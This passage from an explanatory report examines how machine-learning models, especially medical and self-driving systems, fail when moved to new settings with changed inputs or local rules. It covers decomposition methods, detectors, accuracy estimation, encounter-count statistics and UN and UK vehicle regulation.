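| Share of patients, new | 20% | 80% | |
| Error rate, home | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Error rate, new | 10% | 40% | 34% |

The error rises by 22 points. Both the mix of patients and the error rate for inpatients have changed. Because the model is the same, inpatients with the same recorded input must now have different outcomes more often.

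To separate the two, the method invents a shared mix M that favours inputs common to both places:

M(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / [P_S(x) + P_T(x)]

P_S(x) and P_T(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target settings. Here the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both groups, so M is half outpatients and half inpatients. Write L_S(x) and L_T(x) for the model's average loss on input x in each place. The total change is then

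(E_M[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + (E_M[L_T] − E_M[L_S]) + (E_T[L_T] − E_M[L_T])

where E_S, E_M and E_T are averages over the source, shared and target mixes. In the example:

1. Moving from the home mix to the shared mix, with home error rates, raises the error from 12% to 15%. These 3 points come from inputs that the model has met before but finds harder.
2. Switching to the new hospital's error rates, with the same shared mix, raises it from 15% to 25%. These 10 points come from changed answers.
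3. Moving from the shared mix to the new hospital's mix raises it from 25% to 34%. These 9 points come from inputs that were rare in training.

Changed inputs therefore account for 12 of the 22 points and changed answers for 10.

Nobody has a sample of patients from the shared mix, so the method reweights patients from both hospitals. A classifier estimates the probability that an input came from the new hospital, and each home patient gets a weight proportional to that probability. In the example, a home outpatient gets a weight of 0.2 and a home inpatient 0.8, which turns the 80:20 mix into an even one. For patients from the new hospital, the two weights are swapped.

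The result depends on which patient mix is used. The error rate for inpatients rose by 20 points, and inpatients make up 20% of patients at the home hospital and 80% at the new one. Changed answers would therefore account for 4 of the 22 points with the home hospital's mix and 16 with the new hospital's. The shared mix is one sensible compromise, because it compares the two hospitals where both have data.

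The method also needs the inputs to overlap. If a classifier can identify the hospital from almost any X-ray, as in the study by Zech and colleagues, the two sets of images hardly overlap. The method could then provide little evidence of whether the answers had changed, unless someone first reduced the images to features that both hospitals share.

### Income, taxis and accidents

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tables of data in 2023. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They trained 22 kinds of model with a total of more than 86,000 configurations, and highlighted seven moves:

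| Move | Prediction | Accuracy drop, points | Share of drop from changed answers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
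| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

R² measures how closely a model's accuracy in the target setting follows its accuracy in the source setting, and a value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship. The researchers simulated the last move by changing the proportions of younger and older people within California.

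They also counted 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these, changed answers accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a revised and larger version of the paper, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. In its August 2025 edition, changed answers are again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

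This is strong evidence that correcting only for changed inputs will often be inadequate for data of this kind. The 87% figure leaves out pairs with small drops, so it isn't the share of all moves that change the answers. In 17% of the pairs, changed answers accounted for between 50% and 60% of the drop, and a different mix could have put some of those below half.

The same inputs can also go with different outcomes in two places because the data omit a relevant variable, even when the rules are the same. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, the relationship between inputs and outcomes differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the reason, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency to the input,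 the drop in performance shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, so the missing variable explained most of the apparent change in the relationship.

The same column made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota. For Puerto Rico, they also tried adding 250 local examples to the training data. Examples from the group with the largest differences helped more than randomly chosen ones. Both remedies required some knowledge of the target setting.

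Income across US states remains hard to model. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses it as a stress test because nobody knows in advance what kind of shift to expect between two states. The method's confidence intervals improved on those of simpler weighting methods, but for states such as California, New York and Tennessee they still contained the true value less often than they should.

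### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

If the model that performed best in the original setting also performed best elsewhere, developers could choose between models without data from the target setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often true for images. They tested many models on pairs of datasets, including ordinary photographs, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on one dataset against its accuracy on the other. The points lay close to a line, regardless of the model's design, training set size or length of training.

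The models still lost accuracy when they moved. The claim is only that the loss is predictable, so a model that does better in its original setting will probably do better in the new one too. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to estimating accuracy without labels.

Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In WhyShift, R² was at least 0.75 for the two moves where changed inputs caused most of the drop, and at most 0.51 for the five where changed answers caused most of it.

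The earlier example of two countries that disagree on 20% of situations shows why changed answers can break the pattern. Suppose a model is right in 90% of the situations where the countries agree and, by the first country's rule, in 60% of those where they disagree. It scores 84% in the first country and 80% in the second. If it then learns the first country's rule better and gets 90% of the disputed situations right by that rule, its score rises to 90% in the first country but falls to 74% in the second.

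However, changed answers don't always break the pattern. If models improve equally on the shared and the disputed situations, a home accuracy of t gives an accuracy abroad of 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t), or 0.6t + 0.2. This is a perfect line with a shallower slope, though the theoretical floor limits every model to 80% accuracy abroad. The pattern therefore depends on how the models differ from one another as well as on how the countries differ. This may be why the taxi models had an R² of 0.51 although changed answers caused their entire drop, while the accident models had an R² of only 0.04 although changed answers caused 60% of theirs.

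Mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make models with higher home accuracy do worse elsewhere, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). However, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that, for tabular data, improving accuracy at home is likely to improve it elsewhere. A developer without data from the new setting may still do best to pick the most accurate model at home, but the ranking may not hold after a move like the one from California to Oregon.

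Liu and colleagues suggest that the correct label for a given image is less likely to change between settings because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to label it, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Medical images are a partial exception, since a chest X-ray doesn't contain the patient's history or the radiologist's threshold for mentioning pneumonia.

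### Patient mix and local practice

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the patients there may be different, or the staff may test, treat and record them differently. It is usually impossible to tell which from existing records. In the data Zech and colleagues used, the pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai was almost 30 times the rate at NIH. Many of Mount Sinai's images came from patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and its labels also included possible cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues believe that either could produce a large difference, but they lacked the detailed patient data to work out how much each contributed.

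The Epic results have the same problem. Version 2 did worst in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large specialist centres. These centres treat more complex patients, and more of their sepsis cases begin after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict. They also order tests and cultures differently from the other health systems, and four systems are too few to adjust for all these differences.

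Splitting the loss doesn't show whether local conventions caused it either. In the inpatient example, the error rate could have doubled because the new hospital codes diagnoses differently, or because its inpatients are sicker in ways that the record doesn't show. Either cause would produce the same 10 points of changed answers. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, where the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in how a system collects and prepares its data. They found that treating the two separately generally improved estimates of a model's performance, but they tested this with simulated faults, where they knew what had gone wrong.

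Simple experiments could separate the effects of hospital practice from those of differences between patients. One group of radiologists could relabel a sample of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH by the same standard. If the networks scored higher against the new labels, the old labelling habits would explain part of the drop in performance. A hospital that moves its routine blood tests from 4 am to 7 am could compare a model's accuracy in the weeks before and after, when its patients should be much the same.

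## Finding the failure before and after launch

To show that a car is following the wrong rule, someone has to compare the car's behavior with the local rule. Developers would prefer a warning that doesn't require knowing every local rule, and researchers have built several that use only the model's inputs and confidence. These detect some kinds of distribution shift, but a changed convention can go undetected by all of them.

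### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An input detector scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm when the score is too low. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes a simple version that uses the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the detector takes the highest as the score q(x). If q(x) is below a threshold δ, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

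With a confidence threshold of δ = 0.9, a clear stop sign is accepted if the model classifies it with 99% confidence, while a snow-covered one classified with 55% confidence is flagged. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms on ordinary ones.

Suppose a developer moves a model from San Francisco to New York City. At a red light with a clear junction, the model gives turning right a probability of 98%, so the detector raises no alarm. New York bans the turn, but the 98% reflects how consistently San Francisco drivers make it in that situation. The detector is least likely to raise an alarm where San Francisco drivers followed their local rule most consistently, because the model is most confident there. It may, however, raise one on a street with unusual trees, where the two cities have the same rules.

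Some changed rules come with a visible difference. In Singapore, oncoming traffic passes on the car's right, which would be rare in the training data of a Boston-trained model, so a detector might well flag the scene. But the alarm would show only that the scene was unusual, and satellite positioning already shows that the car is in Singapore.

Pretraining a backbone on unlabelled images from both cities, as Naeinian and colleagues probably did, could also stop the detector from raising an alarm by making Singapore's streets look familiar, even if the planner still copied Boston drivers.

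### Surprise at how other cars move

Other drivers' movements reveal more about local rules than the scenery does. A world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, could help detect a different convention because drivers who follow it won't move as predicted. In a "Pittsburgh left", for example, an oncoming car turns when a model trained elsewhere would predict that it waits.

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, a single-author study, tested how well one such model transfers between cities. The model receives the tracks of the car and the 20 nearest road users over 50 time steps. It turns the first 30 steps into internal features, z, and predicts the features of the last 20. The surprise score is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual features:

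s = (1/d) ‖z_pred − z_target‖²

where d is the number of features, 512. Jaiswal trained the model on nuPlan, on Argoverse 2 (described in the study as covering Miami and Austin) or on a mixture. The test used 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenarios that were in none of the training sets.

| Training data | Scenarios | Training runs | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 3 | 0.273 |
| Mixture | 63,000 | 3 | 0.228 |
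| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.264 |
| Mixture | 263,000 | 3 | 0.236 |

The mixture gave a score 16.5% lower than nuPlan alone when each had 63,000 scenarios. Jaiswal concludes that geographic variety predicts transfer better than data volume does.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models trained on the mixture had training data from the test cities. Argoverse 2 supplied about 200,000 of the 263,000 scenarios in the pool, so a random sample of 63,000 would include about 48,000 from Miami and Austin. The nuPlan models had no training data from either city, so their higher surprise may simply reflect being tested in unfamiliar cities. The paper also counts nuPlan as one "geography", although it covers four cities on two continents and includes both left- and right-hand driving.

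The model trained only on Argoverse 2 had far more local data than the smaller mixture but still got a higher surprise score, which suggests that variety helps. But this was a single run that became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, and Jaiswal cautions against treating the result as robust. A fairer test would keep Miami and Austin out of all the training data, then compare equal amounts of data from one city and from several.

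Comparing surprise scores between models is also risky, because each model computes the score from its own internal features. A model whose features vary less could score lower without predicting traffic any better. Measuring error in metres would avoid this problem.

The score has further limits as a warning about local rules. The tracks contain no traffic lights, signs or lane markings, so the model could not distinguish a car that stops for a red light from one that stops for another reason. Jaiswal also intended the score to pick out complex scenes, so a crowded junction can raise it at home too. A developer would have to compare the same manoeuvre in both places, such as left turns across oncoming traffic in Boston and in Pittsburgh. Jaiswal did not try this, but if surprise rose sharply only for those turns, a local custom would be a likely cause.

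### Estimating accuracy without local answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to estimate how accurate a model will be in the target setting before anyone has labelled data from it. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled source examples that it did not train on, and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
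2. Find the threshold t at which the share of answers with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on unlabelled target examples. The share of answers below t is the estimated error rate there.

Suppose 8% of a model's answers in its home city are wrong, and 8% of its answers there have a confidence below 0.7. If 15% of its answers in a new city fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate there is 15%. Garg and colleagues found this way of estimating error two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets.

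The method assumes that the same threshold still matches the error rate after the move, and a changed convention breaks that assumption. The two countries, for example, face identical situations and disagree on 20% of them. If a model is wrong 2% of the time at home, the method also estimates a 2% error rate in the second country, because the inputs are the same and 2% of the answers again fall below the threshold. But if the errors at home were spread evenly, the model gets nearly all the disputed situations wrong in the second country, and its true error rate there is 21.2%.

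Garg and colleagues prove that a developer can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in the target setting only under assumptions strong enough to also determine the right answers there, so a better formula for estimating accuracy would not help.

Unlabelled data can be ambiguous even without a changed rule. Imagine a model that predicts that people at the kerb will cross whenever they face the road. At home, half of them cross. Of those who cross, 90% face the road first, as do 30% of those who don't cross, so the model is wrong 20% of the time. In a new city, 78% of people at the kerb face the road, compared with 60% at home. There are at least two possible reasons:

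- More people there want to cross, 80% instead of 50%, but they behave in the same way beforehand. The model's error rate is then 14%.
- More people there happen to face the road, but those who face it are as likely to cross as at home, and so are those who don't. The error rate is then about 22%.

The unlabelled pictures would be the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can handle both kinds of shift.

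Other methods use labelled data from several places to fit a line relating accuracy to a measure of how much each place differs from the training location. Garg and colleagues point out that this works only if the new place falls on the same line. For example, a line fitted to data from ten American cities would be a poor guide to how accuracy drops in a city where traffic keeps left.

A few labels from local drivers can reveal errors that unlabelled data can't. If a driver from the second country labelled 50 random scenes, the model would get about 11 of them wrong, whereas the confidence method had predicted one error. A developer could collect such labels by running the model in the background while a local person drives, and noting where the model's plan differs from the driver's action. If the model plans to turn at a red light and the driver waits, the developer can check that situation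 against the law. This method has the usual limits of an open-loop test, and some local drivers break the law.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car meets a local rule n times during a trial and follows it every time. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

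(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the rule comes up once every 50 km, the car has to drive 150,000 km. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, or 237,000 km.

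The same 150,000 km provides very different amounts of evidence for different rules:

| The rule comes up every | Encounters in 150,000 km | Upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 50 km | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 km | 150 | 1 in 50 |
| 50,000 km | 3 | 63% |

This is why a developer should count encounters with each rule instead of kilometres. If a rule comes up once every 1,000 km, a car that broke it every time would average only one such violation per 1,000 km, which could look acceptable. The 1.8 million kilometres of European data behind the Dutch approval of Tesla's system would contain about 36,000 encounters with a rule that comes up every 50 km, but those encounters are evidence about the rule only if someone checked what the car did each time.

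A wrong convention is much easier to find than to rule out. If a car breaks a rule in 20% of encounters, 14 encounters give a 96% chance of catching it at least once. A developer can stage those encounters on a test track or drive to streets where the rule applies. Thousands of encounters are needed only to show that the remaining failures are rare.

Encounters must also be varied enough to count as independent. Passing the same junction 3,000 times shows little about how a car will handle other junctions, particularly if it trained on that one. Poh and colleagues found that two versions of DiffusionDrive scored almost the same on their own training scenes, 93.8 and 93.3. On scenes new to both, the version that may have trained on the same streets scored zero in 5.4% of cases, usually because it caused a collision or left the road. The version trained on other streets scored zero in 10.6%.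 A trial on streets from the training data could therefore miss about half of the serious failures.

If a safety driver stops a car from turning on red where that is illegal, that should count as a failure in the trial. A software update can change how the car behaves, so results from before the update may no longer apply. When many rules are tested, a car can also pass some of them by luck. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 on each of 40 rules, about two of the rules would still show no failures after 3,000 encounters each.

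### UN Regulation 171 and the supervising driver

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help to steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It uses "shall" for what a system must always achieve and "shall aim to" for what it may sometimes fail to achieve. Where a system "shall be designed to" do something, authorities mainly check the design, because performance is hard to test directly.

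Much of what the original text requires about local law uses the two weaker forms:

- When the system initiates a manoeuvre, its maker must have designed it to follow national traffic rules. When the driver initiates one, the system doesn't have to ensure that it is legal.
- The system must aim to respect right-of-way rules and to work out the speed limit.
- Where relevant to a manoeuvre, its maker must design it to detect bus, bicycle and taxi lanes, and it must aim to stay out of them.

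The rule on emergency corridors is firmer. A system that can form one may leave its lane to do so only where national rules require and allow it.

The regulation accepts that full compliance may be impossible, because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, and relies on the driver to make up for this. That works best when the driver knows the local rules. If a car mishandles a cycle street in Belgium, a Dutch driver on holiday there may be too unfamiliar with cycle streets to correct it.

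The reporting requirements would also miss most wrong-rule driving. Under the original text, a manufacturer must notify the authority of a collision if someone needed medical assistance or an airbag or similar device went off, and if the system was on during the collision or in the five seconds before it. The yearly report must also cover the distance driven, how often the system shut itself off, how often it had to respond to an unresponsive driver, and how much of the distance drivers covered with a set speed above the detected limit. The list doesn't include traffic violations or the number of times a driver took over. If a car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets in Brussels, the report would not have to include those attempts unless there was a crash or the authority had asked for more information.

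The United Nations (2025) confirmed that amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025. According to *UN R171* (2024), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments introduce provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for skipping some reminders to hold the wheel. The duty to design for national traffic rules now matters more because it applies to those manoeuvres. A UN working party has since adopted a draft of further amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative had reservations, since more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

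### Rules for cars that drive themselves

A fully automated car has no supervising driver to make up for its mistakes. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for such cars, in two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries must put into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that voted for it on 24 June.

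The other text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to those countries on 30 July. They will adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Under the new rules, makers must show that their cars comply with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and must keep monitoring them after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers must also declare the geographic limits within which a system operates. When those limits include a new country, authorities can ask for evidence that the system follows that country's rules.

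The rules don't specify how much evidence is enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says that it forbids the system to cause a collision but sets no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises a session in which Japan's representative explained that authorities will rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring and the maker's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A maker could build its safety case on a count for each local rule or on a large total of uneventful kilometres, and the authority would have to notice the difference.

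Makers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These reports will probably reveal more about local rules if authorities treat a repeated minor violation as significant. The texts can still be adjusted, since GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final proposals in the next phase of amendments.

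Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised cars perform, but leaves much of the detail on reporting to later regulations.

The Act sets no number for "acceptably low", and the unit matters as much as the number. If regulators allowed one failure per 1,000 encounters with each rule, a maker would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure for every rule it claimed to follow. Under a limit of one infraction per 1,000 km overall, a car could break a rare rule every time and still pass.
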